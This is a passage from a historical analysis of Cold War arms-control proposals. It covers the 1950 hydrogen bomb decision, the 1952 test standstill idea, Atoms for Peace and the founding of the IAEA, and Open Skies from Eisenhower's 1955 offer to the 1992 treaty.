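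Kennan's staff had begun meeting on international control on 12 October, but his long memorandum on the subject is dated 20 January 1950, more than three months later. It dealt with atomic weapons in general and questioned American plans to use them first in a war. Hickerson (1950), in *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State for United Nations Affairs*, criticised a draft containing a temporary control plan that relied on a "suppression formula" from a 1947 article by Arthur Squires and Cuthbert Daniel, who also called for a moratorium on atomic power. In the draft, Kennan's staff described the existing UN plan as "a good position to rest on" if Washington did not want international control, but they left this remark out of the final version.

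Hickerson wanted to keep the UN plan, which 49 countries had reaffirmed in November. He doubted that the Soviet Union would find inspection under the temporary plan any more acceptable, and he thought it made no sense to give up atomic bombs unless the Soviet Union cut its army. The argument never became urgent, because Truman had almost decided by the time Kennan finished.

### A seven-minute meeting

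On 9 November Truman received the commissioners' views, and three of the five opposed the Super. Ten days later he appointed a special committee of Acheson, Lilienthal and Louis Johnson, the Secretary of Defense. According to a 1982 essay in The New York Review of Books by McGeorge Bundy, later a national security adviser, the three men met only twice, on 22 December and 31 January, because Johnson and Lilienthal quarrelled so badly that Acheson preferred to negotiate with each separately.

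Acheson lost interest in restraint during these weeks. His advisers agreed that he must assume the Soviet Union was working on the weapon, and Oppenheimer could not persuade him that the Soviets would follow an American example. An associate remembered Acheson asking how anyone could "persuade a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. This objection did not apply to the pledge proposed by Fermi and Rabi, under which the United States would hold back only if others agreed to do the same. Bundy found no evidence that Acheson ever studied their proposal.

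The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued in a paper submitted on 13 January that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon. By 19 January Truman found the paper persuasive. The committee brought him its recommendation on 31 January, in a meeting that lasted seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build the weapon. Everyone nodded, and he said that in that case there was no choice.

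Truman (1950), in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, promised to continue work on the bomb "until a satisfactory plan for international control of atomic energy is achieved". He made the Soviet Union no new offer. The permanent members of the UN's atomic commission had been consulting in closed sessions, but the Soviet Union had begun a boycott of UN meetings in January 1950.

Political conditions were hostile to an agreement. The Berlin blockade had ended only in May 1949, the Communists had won in China, and Truman's critics accused him of weakness. The public may have been more open to an offer than he assumed. A Gallup poll around the time of the announcement found 73 per cent in favour of the bomb and 18 per cent against, but about half wanted to try for an agreement with the Soviet Union first. The public had heard almost no debate, because Truman had forbidden officials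 and scientific advisers to discuss the subject.

### Who would have written the proposal?

Just before the Soviet test, nobody had a proposal for renouncing hydrogen bombs in particular. There was a detailed plan for controlling atomic energy in general, but the Soviet Union had already rejected it. All other proposals came after the test.

| Proposal | Terms | Check on cheating | How far it got |
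|---|---|---|---|
| Majority annex, October 1949 | The United States renounces the Super alone | None | Advice in a secret report |
| Fermi and Rabi, October 1949 | All nations pledge not to develop or build it | Detection of tests | Three sentences in a secret report |
| Acheson, November 1949 | A pause of 18 to 24 months, joint if possible | Four observers on each side, or none | Remarks at a staff meeting |
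| Kennan, January 1950 | A temporary control plan for atomic energy | Inspection | A memorandum, too late for the decision |

Kennan's paper was the only proposal developed beyond an idea, the first degree of readiness, and it addressed a different problem. Drafting a usable version of the Fermi–Rabi pledge required physicists who understood how to detect tests and diplomats who could write terms for Moscow. The special committee's staff was the obvious place to bring them together. Truman's naval aide, Robert Dennison, had suggested that Kennan, Oppenheimer and Conant serve on it, but the positions went to less independent officials, who kept to their own agencies' agendas.

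The General Advisory Committee's members had meanwhile gone home and obeyed the secrecy rules. There is no record that anyone asked Fermi or Rabi to explain their idea further. Rabi later regretted that he and his colleagues had left the lobbying to the other side. Scientists outside the government could not help, because they didn't know what officials were discussing. They were still arguing about the UN plan of 1946. The Federation of American Scientists' *A New View on International Atomic Control* (1949) reported that members of one chapter wanted Washington to stop presenting that plan on a "like-it-or-leave-it basis".

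Bundy thought one more discussion might have turned the pledge into a test ban, which seems optimistic given the problem of the booster. But officials had three months, and the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants had designed a much more complicated scheme in seven weeks. The pledge remained an idea because nobody had the job of developing it.

### The test standstill of 1952

A second chance came before the first full test of a hydrogen bomb. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had found a workable design in 1951, and the AEC planned to test it in the Pacific on 1 November 1952. In April 1952 Acheson appointed a Panel of Consultants on Disarmament. Oppenheimer chaired it, its members included Vannevar Bush and the CIA's Allen Dulles, and Bundy was its secretary.

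Bush wanted to postpone the test and first propose that neither side explode a thermonuclear device. Like Fermi and Rabi, he relied on the fact that each side could detect a large test without sending inspectors. He believed that once one country had shown that the weapon worked, the last chance to prevent it would be gone. The panel gave Acheson a paper in favour of delay, pointing out that the test was due three days before a presidential election, so the next president would inherit the consequences without having had a choice. Soviet scientists might also learn something from the debris.

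The proposed standstill was closer to a design than anything in 1949, since it had a definite obligation and a means of checking compliance, but it was not a draft treaty. It also meant stopping a programme that was about to succeed. In *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*, William Foster, the acting Secretary of Defense, had cited the recent advances as a reason for the special committee to reconsider the scale of the effort. Acheson would not try to stop the test, and according to Bundy nobody asked Truman to delay it for a standstill. The test went ahead on 1 November. The panel's final report, in January 1953, called for more candour with the public about nuclear weapons, a recommendation that the Eisenhower administration took up.

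### Was it a missed chance?

Bundy thought Truman had made the right decision on the options in front of him, because no president could have survived renouncing the weapon alone and then watching the Soviet Union build one. The missed chance, in Bundy's view, was a joint ban on thermonuclear tests, an option Truman never saw. Such a ban would have let theoretical work continue and required no inspectors on Soviet soil. Bundy did not say that Stalin would have accepted it. He had also worked on the 1952 panel, so he was partly defending an idea he knew from his own work there.

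Barton Bernstein and Galison call Truman's decision "virtually inevitable", given his own inclinations, his worry about Congress and the public, and his respect for Acheson's judgement. They also find the advisers' reasoning incomplete. Fermi and Rabi implied that the United States would need the Super if the Soviet Union built one, although they had said that atomic bombs were enough for retaliation.

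The two views are compatible, because Truman could have lacked an option that probably would not have changed his decision. Truman wanted to act before a public debate could begin, and a pledge would have required him to wait for an answer from Moscow. A finished draft might have made an offer possible, but there is little sign that he was looking for one.

Sakharov was even more sceptical about the Soviet side. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and Beria already understood the weapon's potential and that nothing could have made them give it up. In his view, they would have taken American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness, and exploited it. Sakharov was a junior physicist in 1950 and had no part in Stalin's decisions, but he knew how those in charge treated the project, and his account fits what is known of Stalin's attitude in 1946.

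If Sakharov was right, an offer would probably have failed, but the failure might have done the United States little harm. Bundy cites the physicist Herbert York, who compared the two countries' tests. York concluded that the United States could have waited for the first Soviet thermonuclear test and still caught up in time, protected meanwhile by its much larger stockpile of atomic bombs. That Soviet test came in August 1953 and was far less powerful than the American one of 1952. The Soviet Union did not test a two-stage bomb, the type that Teller and Ulam had designed, until November 1955. Making an offer therefore carried little strategic risk, despite the large political risk to Truman.

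Stalin's determination alone could explain the outcome, so the decision is weak evidence that agreement requires a ready proposal and an expert network. It is more useful for understanding how an offer gets made. Acheson, the official best placed to make one, briefly favoured a joint pause, but he had no paper that could answer his first objections.

### A plan for rearmament

On the day he approved the Super, Truman also ordered a review of American strategy. Lilienthal had hoped to use such a review to delay the bomb. The National Security Council's *NSC 68* quotes the paper recommending the review, which raised the question of whether studying the weapon's feasibility would prejudge the larger decision to build it. But Truman secretly ordered an all-out effort on the bomb in early March, before the review was finished.

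Paul Nitze, who had succeeded Kennan at the Policy Planning Staff, led the drafting, and his group delivered the paper on 7 April 1950. It called for a rapid build-up of American and allied strength, and for a stockpile of hydrogen bombs if they proved feasible and useful. It rejected a promise not to use nuclear weapons first. The paper gave no cost estimate, and Truman, who wanted to hold down military spending, did not approve the plan at once.

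Then North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June. By 5 September defence officials were discussing the forces and budgets that the plan required, according to a memorandum filed with *A Report to the President* (1950), the Air Force Association's copy of NSC-68. Truman adopted NSC-68's conclusions as policy at the end of that month. He had originally asked Congress for about $13.5 billion for defence in fiscal year 1951, and Congress eventually authorised about $48 billion. Some of the increase paid for the war, but much went to the wider build-up that Nitze had proposed.

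NSC-68 fits Kingdon's account of solutions that exist before a policy window opens. It had no budget, so it was less complete than a treaty text, but one government could adopt it alone, without a means of verification or any trust between American and Soviet experts.

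## Atoms for Peace, 1953–57

On 8 December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly that the nuclear powers hand over part of their bomb material to a new international agency, which would put it to peaceful use. His proposal led to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in 1957 and still inspects nuclear plants around the world. The documents of 1953 show a much less orderly process than the common account, in which Stalin's death gave Washington an opening and Atoms for Peace was the initiative it had prepared for that moment. If that account were right, Atoms for Peace would be a clear example of a ready proposal meeting a policy window.

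### Nine months of drafting

Stalin died on 5 March 1953. According to his speechwriter Emmet Hughes, Eisenhower complained to his cabinet that experts had talked about this event for years, but the government's files contained no plan for it. Hughes published the remark a decade later, but records from that spring support it. In minutes published by the U.S. State Department, C. D. Jackson, Eisenhower's adviser on psychological warfare, urged the National Security Council to seize its greatest opportunity in many years. Hughes described the choice as acting quickly or letting American silence make the new Soviet leaders nervous. Officials approved the Psychological Strategy Board's *Plan for Psychological Exploitation of Stalin's Death* (1953) only on 23 April, seven weeks after Stalin's death.

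In his *Chance for Peace* speech on 16 April, Eisenhower (1953) challenged the new Soviet leadership to abandon Stalin's methods. He named international control of atomic energy as one aim of future talks, but said no country had a perfect formula for disarmament.

Most of the eventual UN speech came from a separate project called Operation Candor. It was a plan to tell Americans the truth about nuclear war, as the Panel of Consultants had advised in January. The panel had also suggested figures for an arms agreement, which NuclearPolicy101's *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* (2021) describes as hardly precise. A memorandum of 22 July, summarised by the Eisenhower Foundation, outlined six fifteen-minute broadcasts on subjects such as communism and Soviet military strength.

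The technological shock came in August, when the Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, announced on the 8th that the United States no longer had a monopoly on the hydrogen bomb, and the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device four days later. The columnists Alsop and Alsop reported in *Operation Candor* that the administration had decided on the campaign before the test, and that the test then strengthened the campaign's supporters. Norberg (1953), one of Candor's advisers, wanted to answer Malenkov by stressing American science and industry (*Project Candor Adviser Proposes Using Soviet Hydrogen Bomb Claims*). Officials therefore first used the shock in a publicity campaign.

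The idea of pooling bomb material came afterwards. Jackson (1955), in *C. D. Jackson Explains the Origins and Development*, credited it to Eisenhower and dated it to August. Robert Cutler, the president's national security adviser, passed the idea on in a memorandum to Lewis Strauss, an early advocate of the hydrogen bomb who now chaired the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). That memorandum is probably a better guide than Jackson's memory. The U.S. State Department's *Policy of the United States With Respect to Atomic Energy* lists it between papers of 9 and 14 September. On 17 September Strauss (1953), in *Atomic Energy Commission Memorandum to President Eisenhower on Soviet Thermonuclear Capabilities*, replied that the idea deserved study but was impractical for now because Washington knew too little about Soviet stockpiles.

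Two weeks later the pool was still not in the speech. On 2 October Jackson told Eisenhower in the White House's *Briefing memo for Saturday's "Candor" breakfast* (1953) that the draft covered the bomb and continental defence well enough, but "What is missing is the 'package'". Its most hopeful offer was a withdrawal of Soviet and Allied troops from Germany. Jackson wanted a new proposal that met three tests:

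1. The Soviet Union could accept it if it was at all reasonable.
2. Soviet acceptance would not seriously weaken the West.
3. Soviet rejection or delay would make clear to the world who was to blame for the arms race.

An offer that passed all three tests would be useful to Washington whatever Moscow replied, so there was less pressure to work out the details first. Jackson also wanted only a small group to discuss the subject until a draft was nearly acceptable. The staffs of the State Department, the Pentagon and the AEC, which included the people best able to turn an idea into a design, would not examine it until then.

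On 28 November, Eisenhower was still making heavy handwritten changes to his speech (*Draft of President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" Address to the United Nations*, 1953). On 28 December, nearly three weeks after he gave it, Robert Bowie of the Policy Planning Staff had got only as far as setting out what a control system would have to cover. His *Atomic Control Plan* (1953) listed the production, storage and use of atomic material, and noted the risk of secret production outside the known plants.

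The common account is therefore wrong about how prepared the administration was. When Stalin died, the administration wanted to act and had a panel's rough figures, and by the time the Soviet Union tested its device, it had a plan for broadcasts. The pool of fissile material was only an idea, the first degree of readiness, and there is no good evidence that anyone had written it down before September. The administration hoped to exploit a change of leadership in Moscow, but it improvised its way of doing so.

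### How the pool was supposed to work

In his *Atoms for Peace Speech* (1953), Eisenhower proposed that the governments principally involved jointly contribute uranium and fissile material (material that can sustain a chain reaction) to an agency under the United Nations. The agency would store and guard the material, then allocate it to medicine, agriculture and electricity generation. The first contributions would be small, and the countries concerned would settle the amounts in private talks.

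This avoided the quarrel over inspection that had helped to defeat the Baruch Plan, because an agency can weigh the material it receives without sending anyone into a Soviet factory. Eisenhower thought more ambitious schemes were unrealistic. According to the Eisenhower Foundation's summary of his memorandum of 31 December, he doubted that the Soviet Union would ever accept the inspection that total disarmament required. He also worried about America's strategic position if all atomic weapons disappeared.

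The larger aim was to shrink both stockpiles. In *Looking back*, David Fischer explains that withdrawals would continue until neither side had enough material for a surprise "knock-out" blow, and that a monitored halt to new production would eventually follow. Fischer helped negotiate the agency's statute and worked for the agency until 1981.

The size of the contributions mattered because the two stockpiles were so unequal. If the United States had 100 units of material and the Soviet Union had 20, contributions of 10 units each would leave them with 90 and 10, raising the American advantage from 5:1 to 9:1. Cutler made a similar calculation in his memorandum to Strauss, suggesting an amount that the United States could spare but the Soviet Union would find hard to match. The wider lead that made the plan attractive to Washington also gave Moscow less reason to accept it.

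Contributions also had to exceed production to shrink a country's stockpile. If the Soviet Union gave up 10 units a year and made 15, its stockpile would still grow by 5. Outsiders could not tell whether a stockpile was growing without inspecting the plants, so the scheme only postponed the problem of verification.

### From refusal to a statute

The Soviet government agreed to private talks, but it also called on governments to promise unconditionally never to use atomic, hydrogen or other weapons of mass destruction. The U.S. State Department's *Index* to its papers for these years lists preliminary discussions about where to meet and who should attend, and then meetings between Secretary of State John Foster Dulles and the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. In April 1954 the Soviet Union refused to go ahead. It argued that giving up a small part of each stockpile would not slow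 the arms race, and that peaceful reactors would produce material for weapons. The second objection was technically correct, since any uranium-fuelled reactor makes plutonium.

The United States responded by separating the agency from disarmament and planning it with allies. Early in September 1954 Eisenhower announced that it would go ahead with other countries, and later that month the Soviet Union said it was willing to resume talks. The timing suggests Moscow did not want to be left out of an organisation that its rivals would otherwise control. Joining would also now require little sacrifice, because nobody was asking the Soviet Union to give up a significant part of its stockpile. In December the General Assembly endorsed the agency unanimously.

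American officials wrote the first draft of a statute in 1954, about a year after the speech. Twelve countries revised it in Washington early in 1956, and in October a conference of 81 countries approved it unanimously in New York. *Negotiating the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* treats the success of these negotiations as their most significant feature. The Soviet invasion of Hungary in November did not stop ratification. Jalouneix (2017), in *Background information*, dates the start of the agency to July 1957, after 26 countries had ratified the statute.

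The statute included safeguards, checks that a country is not diverting peaceful nuclear material to weapons. The agency could examine a plant's design, require records and send inspectors, but mainly where it had supplied the material or a government had asked for safeguards. India objected that the safeguards would burden countries that needed foreign help and leave the nuclear powers alone. The conference compromised on how much plutonium a country could keep.

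This outcome counts against the claim that a ready proposal is necessary. A thermonuclear test led to an agreement, although before the test nobody seems to have had the central idea, let alone a design. The Acheson–Lilienthal report offers only a weak defence of the claim. It had already proposed putting dangerous material under an international body, but the main feature of its 1946 design was that this body would own the world's mines and reactors, which Eisenhower's agency would not. A better defence is that officials had three years between the test and the statute to write a proposal, and that the finished agreement did not limit any nuclear power's weapons. The case shows that governments can prepare late for a modest agreement, but it is poor evidence that they could do so for a demanding one.

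### Scientists meet in Geneva

In August 1955 the United Nations brought more than 1,400 scientists from 73 countries to Geneva for a conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. The United States had proposed it, and its planners included Isidor Rabi, one of the two physicists behind the 1949 pledge idea, and Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, who had advised the Soviet delegation in 1946. Physicists from both blocs could compare measurements that each side had made in secret, and the Americans displayed a working reactor. Fischer writes that the conference revealed almost all the secrets of nuclear technology.

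The Geneva conference brought the two sides closer to a transnational expert network than anything had in 1946 or 1949. Comparing measurements gave the scientists some reason to trust one another, and men such as Rabi and Skobeltsyn had access to their governments. But the conference took place nearly a year after the Soviet Union had agreed to resume talks, so it cannot explain that decision, though it may have made the final negotiations easier. It also covered only peaceful technology, and the experts from six countries who stayed on to discuss safeguards did not agree on a system.

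### What survived of the original plan

Fischer lists four tasks that Eisenhower had in mind for the agency. None of them was in early prospect when it opened.

| Intended task | Position in 1957 |
|---|---|
| Draw down American and Soviet bomb material | Plainly not going to happen |
| Distribute scarce nuclear material, especially for electricity | Material was plentiful, and competitive nuclear power was years away |
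| Apply safeguards to that material | The agency had no safeguards system and nothing to safeguard |
| Share nuclear information | The Geneva conference had already released most of it |

The contributions show how little remained of the proposed pool. Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* records that the United States pledged 5,000 kg of uranium-235, plus enough to match what other countries gave. The Soviet Union pledged 50 kg, roughly the amount in the Hiroshima bomb, and Britain pledged 20 kg. Between 1952 and 1960, the American arsenal grew from 1,200 warheads to 18,700, and the Soviet arsenal from 50 to 1,700.

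Fischer calls the pool a "technical fix" that could not work until both governments had made a political decision to reduce their arsenals. This fits the rival explanation that politics decides the outcome. A more detailed proposal might have exposed the problems with unequal stockpiles and new production earlier, but it would not have given Moscow a reason to surrender scarce material.

The United States also supplied other countries directly, which left the agency with little to distribute. *Research Reactors for Foreign Application*, by the AEC's director of reactor development, examined designs for small reactors that Washington could help build abroad under bilateral agreements. The National Security Council had specified that their fuel not be of weapons quality. Washington did not follow this rule everywhere. Fischer notes that it later supplied South Africa with reactor fuel enriched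 to 90 per cent.

### Did it spread the bomb?

Critics have argued that Atoms for Peace helped countries towards nuclear weapons. In 1966 the British writer Leonard Beaton said that "only a social psychologist could hope to explain" why the nuclear powers had spread the industry needed to make such weapons. India provides the best evidence for this view. In the mid-1950s Canada agreed to supply it with a research reactor, and the United States agreed to supply heavy water to run the reactor. India promised peaceful use in return but did not have to accept inspections. It used plutonium from that reactor in its nuclear explosion of 1974.

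Fischer replies that governments could have slowed the spread of nuclear technology but not stopped it, and that only the United States was willing to lead in attaching controls. He adds that whether a country built a bomb depended more on its security needs than on its suppliers. His argument is persuasive about the long run, and the Soviet and British programmes had already shown that secrecy would not preserve a monopoly. It is weaker as a defence of policy in the 1950s, when slowing the spread was valuable in itself and suppliers often shipped material before there were international inspectors to track it.

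The agency did not carry out its first safeguards inspection until 1962, at a Norwegian research reactor, and American and Soviet views on safeguards began to converge only in 1963. Even then, its checks covered individual plants and shipments of fuel, so a country could run other plants without them. The agency also has no authority to punish violators (Toynbee Prize Foundation 2024, reviewing Elisabeth Roehrlich's history of the agency).

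But the inspectorate already existed when governments wanted stronger controls. The negotiators of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries gave up the right to build nuclear weapons, could assign verification to an organisation that both superpowers had joined and that had several years of experience. Governments turned to the same agency for the accident conventions of 1986.

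## Open Skies, rejected in 1955 and signed in 1992

On 21 July 1955, at a summit in Geneva, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's aircraft photograph their whole territory. The Soviet leaders refused. In May 1989 President George H. W. Bush made a broader version of the offer, and in March 1992 the members of NATO and of the former Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, signed a treaty that grew out of it. Both attempts had the same central idea, so comparing them helps to separate the effect of a proposal from the effect of politics. The comparison is imperfect because 34 years passed between the two offers and the proposal became much more detailed.

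### The Quantico panel

By the time of the 1955 offer, the United States and the Soviet Union had both tested thermonuclear devices, and American officials had a general fear of surprise attack, but no single frightening event had preceded the offer.

The idea came from a panel of outside experts that met at the Marine base at Quantico, Virginia, in June 1955. Nelson Rockefeller, who had succeeded C. D. Jackson as a special assistant to Eisenhower, assembled the panel, and Walt Rostow, an economic historian, chaired it. The State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation at the Geneva Conference* lists "free overflights of aircraft" and mutual inspection of military installations among the panel's suggestions. Corso (1955), in *Report of the Quantico Vulnerabilities Panel*, told a colleague that unrealistic proposals cancelled out most of the panel report's good points.

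Rockefeller then prepared a booklet for the president titled "Psychological Strategy at Geneva". Secretary of State Dulles glanced through it on 12 July and told Rockefeller that he questioned whether it was proper for the president to get such advice from outside the State Department (State Department, *Memorandum of a Conversation*, 1955). He noted that many of the proposals contradicted the department's policy.

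By 20 July the argument was mostly about presentation. Livingston Merchant, a senior diplomat who attended that evening's meeting with Eisenhower, recalled in the State Department's *July 20, 1955* that nobody opposed the idea. The participants debated whether Eisenhower should include it in a general speech on disarmament or present it alone. They also agreed to keep it secret from the British, the French and the rest of their own delegation.

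Within a week, American leaders gave different answers about whether Open Skies was a real offer or a test that the Soviet Union would fail in public. At Geneva Eisenhower presented it as a first step towards inspection and disarmament. On 25 July he told Americans that its principal purpose was to convince everyone of Western sincerity, and described an inspection system as "another idea". The next day Dulles said that the proposal would let each side see that the other was not planning a massive surprise attack. *Open Skies* (Dunay, Krasznai and colleagues, 2004) cites the historian John Lewis Gaddis, who thought that Eisenhower's fear of surprise attack was genuine but that the offer was also part of a campaign to discredit Soviet peace proposals. These motives could coexist, as they had in Jackson's three tests for Atoms for Peace.

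Dunay and colleagues find no record of major preparation. That slightly understates the work of the panel and of the officials who discussed its idea in Paris before the summit. But the proposal was still only an idea, the first degree of readiness, because nobody had settled how many flights to make, what cameras they would carry or who would supply the aircraft.

### "100 percent negative"

In *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference*, Eisenhower (1955) proposed that each country give the other a complete blueprint of its military establishments and provide facilities for the other's aerial photography. The visitors could take as many pictures as they liked and study them at home.

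Nikolai Bulganin, the Soviet premier, had opened that afternoon's discussion of disarmament by asking for ceilings on armed forces and a promise not to use nuclear weapons first. As in 1946, the Soviets wanted commitments on weapons at the start, while the Americans wanted inspection before reductions.

Bulganin responded politely to Eisenhower's speech. But at the buffet afterwards Nikita Khrushchev, the Communist Party leader, was "100 percent negative", according to Bohlen's *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet* (1955). Khrushchev said the plan would only help the two intelligence services confirm the fragments of information they already had, while leaving armaments as they were. He added that he thought Eisenhower was sincere.

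Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the defence minister, sided with Khrushchev. He and Eisenhower had known each other as allied commanders, and theirs was the closest thing to a trusted connection between the two delegations, but it did not help much. After lunch with Zhukov the day before, Eisenhower had remarked, "He is not the man I used to know".

In August, Bulganin publicly justified the Soviet refusal by saying that both countries were so large they could hide anything and that the plan ignored forces stationed in other countries. The second objection had some merit, because the United States had a growing network of bases abroad. In October, Washington extended its offer to cover overseas bases, but Moscow still refused.

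Soviet secrecy was probably the main obstacle. Foreigners could learn a great deal about the United States without the flights, so the flights would have revealed much more about the Soviet Union than about the United States. Dunay and colleagues quote the arms control specialist Allan Krass, who argued that in 1955 the United States had the weapons to attack Soviet nuclear forces but lacked accurate targets. A photograph showing that no attack was coming would also have shown American bombers where to strike. Dunay and colleagues doubt that any American politician planned such an attack, but Soviet leaders could hardly rely on that. A more detailed proposal would not have answered this objection, because Khrushchev objected to the photographs themselves.

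The refusal did not even bring Washington the propaganda victory that some advisers wanted. *Open Skies vs. Closed Doors*, an Air & Space Forces Magazine commentary written while Open Skies was still American policy, argues that the offer had become a handicap in negotiations and had given the Soviet Union a bargaining asset.

### Opening the skies without permission

Eisenhower had already approved the U-2, a spy plane designed to fly above the reach of Soviet fighters, so he did not depend on Soviet consent. U-2s flew over the Soviet Union from July 1956 until May 1960, when a Soviet missile brought one down near Sverdlovsk. The American government denied the spying until the Soviet Union produced evidence.

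The U-2 gave Washington some of the information that Open Skies would have provided, without letting Soviet aircraft over the United States. This reduced the American incentive to improve the offer. The flights also gave Moscow proof that the United States used aerial photography for espionage. Experts discussed aerial inspection again at the 1958 talks on surprise attack, but diplomats didn't keep a text of Open Skies under negotiation in any forum, the way they later did for other treaties.

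### What had changed by 1989

Four developments made Bush's offer easier to accept than Eisenhower's:

- **Satellites.** From the 1960s both superpowers could photograph each other from orbit. Aircraft still had uses, but they would expose far fewer secrets.
- **Soviet politics.** Mikhail Gorbachev had made *glasnost*, or openness, a public policy, and could not easily refuse a plan for more of it.
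- **Inspection.** At a conference in Stockholm on military exercises in Europe, Soviet negotiators called aerial inspection legalised spying until 20 days before the end. Then, in late August 1986, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, announced that Moscow would accept inspection on the ground and from the air. He had personally opposed it, so the decision came from the political leadership.
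- **Other countries.** Eisenhower had addressed only the Soviet Union. The Canadian prime minister, Brian Mulroney, urged Bush to include the allies on both sides. The Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* notes that the flights gave countries without satellites a way to gather information themselves.

Like Eisenhower in 1955, Bush used his Open Skies offer to test Moscow in public. He said at Texas A&M University on 12 May 1989 that Soviet willingness to accept would reveal a commitment to change. Since both offers were public tests, that feature cannot explain why the first failed and the second succeeded.

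### From the speech to the treaty

Bush's proposal was hardly more detailed than Eisenhower's. His staff had picked Open Skies during a review of arms control initiatives, and he had not briefed the NATO allies before the speech. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies then estimated that one Warsaw Pact flight a week, with enough notice, would not endanger secret American programmes. By December NATO had agreed on a paper setting out the basic elements, including flight quotas, aircraft and access to territory. So it took about seven months to turn the idea into a design, which is the second degree of readiness.

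Because the allies had prepared the paper in advance, they didn't have to improvise. But they had found it so hard to agree among themselves that they then resisted changing it much.

In January 1990, before anyone had finished a treaty text, Canada and Hungary tested part of the verification by flying a Canadian C-130 Hercules transport plane over Hungary. Spencer (1990) reported the flight in *Opening the Sky* shortly before the first conference.

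Foreign ministers from 23 countries opened the talks in Ottawa on 12 February 1990. German reunification took up much of their attention, and after two weeks the delegations still disagreed on every major issue. A second conference, in Budapest from 23 April to 10 May, made little more progress, although organisers had reserved the following two days for a signing ceremony.

| Issue | NATO's early position | Soviet position | Treaty of 1992 |
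|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | A large and varied set | Optical cameras, and radar with a coarse resolution of 10 metres | Optical and video cameras, infrared scanners, and radar with a resolution of 3 metres |
| Aircraft | The observing country brings its own | The observed country supplies it | The observed country chooses |
| Images | Little enthusiasm for general sharing | Equal access for every party | Any party can buy a copy |
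| Territory | All territory of the parties | Some areas closed for national security, but bases in other countries open | All territory of the parties, with limits only for safety and near some borders |

The dispute over aircraft reflected the old worry about espionage, as the Soviet military feared that foreign planes would carry hidden sensors. In 1990 Secretary of State James Baker and the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, worked out a compromise. The Soviet Union would open all its airspace, and any observed country could require visitors to use aircraft it provided, which was known as the taxi option. Moscow also demanded flights over bases in third countries, reviving Bulganin's complaint of 1955, and dropped this demand only late in the talks.

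Open Skies gained a new use in November 1990, when the same countries signed a treaty limiting tanks, artillery and other conventional weapons in Europe. Before signing, the Soviet Union moved about 57,300 pieces of equipment outside the treaty area, mostly beyond the Urals, where inspectors could not go but Open Skies aircraft could. In return, Soviet strategists wanted to fly over the United States and Canada.

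Even so, Dunay and colleagues write that the remaining differences seemed unbridgeable until the failed coup against Gorbachev in August 1991. When delegates met in Vienna in early September, the Soviet team had no new instructions but was so sure of getting them that it began to discuss compromises. The parties drafted about a third of the text by Christmas and signed the treaty in Helsinki on 24 March 1992.

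The speed of the agreement once the politics changed is the best evidence in this case that preparation helped. The negotiators already had a design, a trial flight and two rounds of negotiation to build on. But the same preparation had failed to produce an agreement for the previous year and a half. A political event broke the deadlock, so the case provides little evidence about how governments respond to a frightening technology.

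The Open Skies case also gives little support to the idea that agreement needs an existing network of independent experts, because ministers and diplomats supplied much of the trust and access that mattered. Canada commissioned technical papers for all the delegations, and experts met in working groups, but this work was part of the official talks. Dunay and colleagues credit the main advances to politicians. Besides Baker and Shevardnadze, they single out Hans-Dietrich Genscher, the German foreign minister, who had earned some trust in Moscow during the negotiations on reunification and proposed restarting the talks in 1991.

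### Quotas, cameras and shared images

Each party must accept a fixed number of flights a year, its passive quota, and can normally conduct the same number itself. The full quota is 42 for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus together, 12 for Germany and 2 for Portugal. For the first three years, parties had to accept only 75 per cent of these numbers, which meant 31 flights for Russia and Belarus. Almost every party wanted to fly over Russia, so the negotiators shared out 28 of those flights, including eight for the United States, and reserved three for Sweden and Finland, which they expected to join.

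An observing country gives at least 72 hours' notice before its team arrives. The team then submits a flight plan, and the host has at least 24 hours to examine it before take-off. The team must finish its flight within 96 hours of arriving. This schedule gives the host time to hide movable equipment but not an airfield or a factory.

The treaty limits the sensors so that flights can provide reassurance while restricting espionage. Optical cameras have a resolution of 30 centimetres, enough to distinguish a tank from a truck but not for detailed technical analysis. The meaning of "30 centimetres" caused trouble. The treaty defines resolution as the smallest distance at which two objects on the ground appear separate, but after signature the commission that administers the treaty adopted a different measure, under which the cameras can separate objects only if they are at least about 60 centimetres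 apart.

The aircraft may not transmit images during the flight, so that nobody can use them to guide an immediate attack. Both the observing and the observed country receive the images, and any other party to the treaty can buy a copy. A country with only one flight of its own can therefore study images from many other countries' flights.

### How much came from 1955?

The treaty took its name from Eisenhower's offer, as well as its central idea that rival states would let unarmed aircraft photograph their territory. Little else in the text came from him. The treaty left out his proposed exchange of military blueprints and added quotas, sensor limits and sharing with third countries.

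The negotiators had more recent models than the Geneva offer of 1955. They based the timetable for flights on the inspection procedures of the conventional forces treaty. The Stockholm rules of 1986 had already put a representative of the host country on board and let the host's team check the aircraft's position. Diplomats who had never heard of the Geneva offer could have written a similar treaty from these models.

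The old proposal probably had more influence on the choice of initiative. Dunay and colleagues write that Bush's staff considered Open Skies partly for historical reasons. It was an American idea with a familiar name, and it happened to suit Gorbachev's promises. This modestly supports Friedman's maxim about available ideas. But changes in politics and technology explain why Moscow refused in 1955 and accepted in 1992 much better than anything in Eisenhower's speech does.

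### Entry into force and withdrawal

Russia, Belarus and Ukraine did not complete ratification until 2000–01, so the treaty entered into force on 1 January 2002. Governments used the delay to carry out nearly 400 test flights, so by the time official flights began that August, they had tried out the verification procedures far more thoroughly than most treaties allow.

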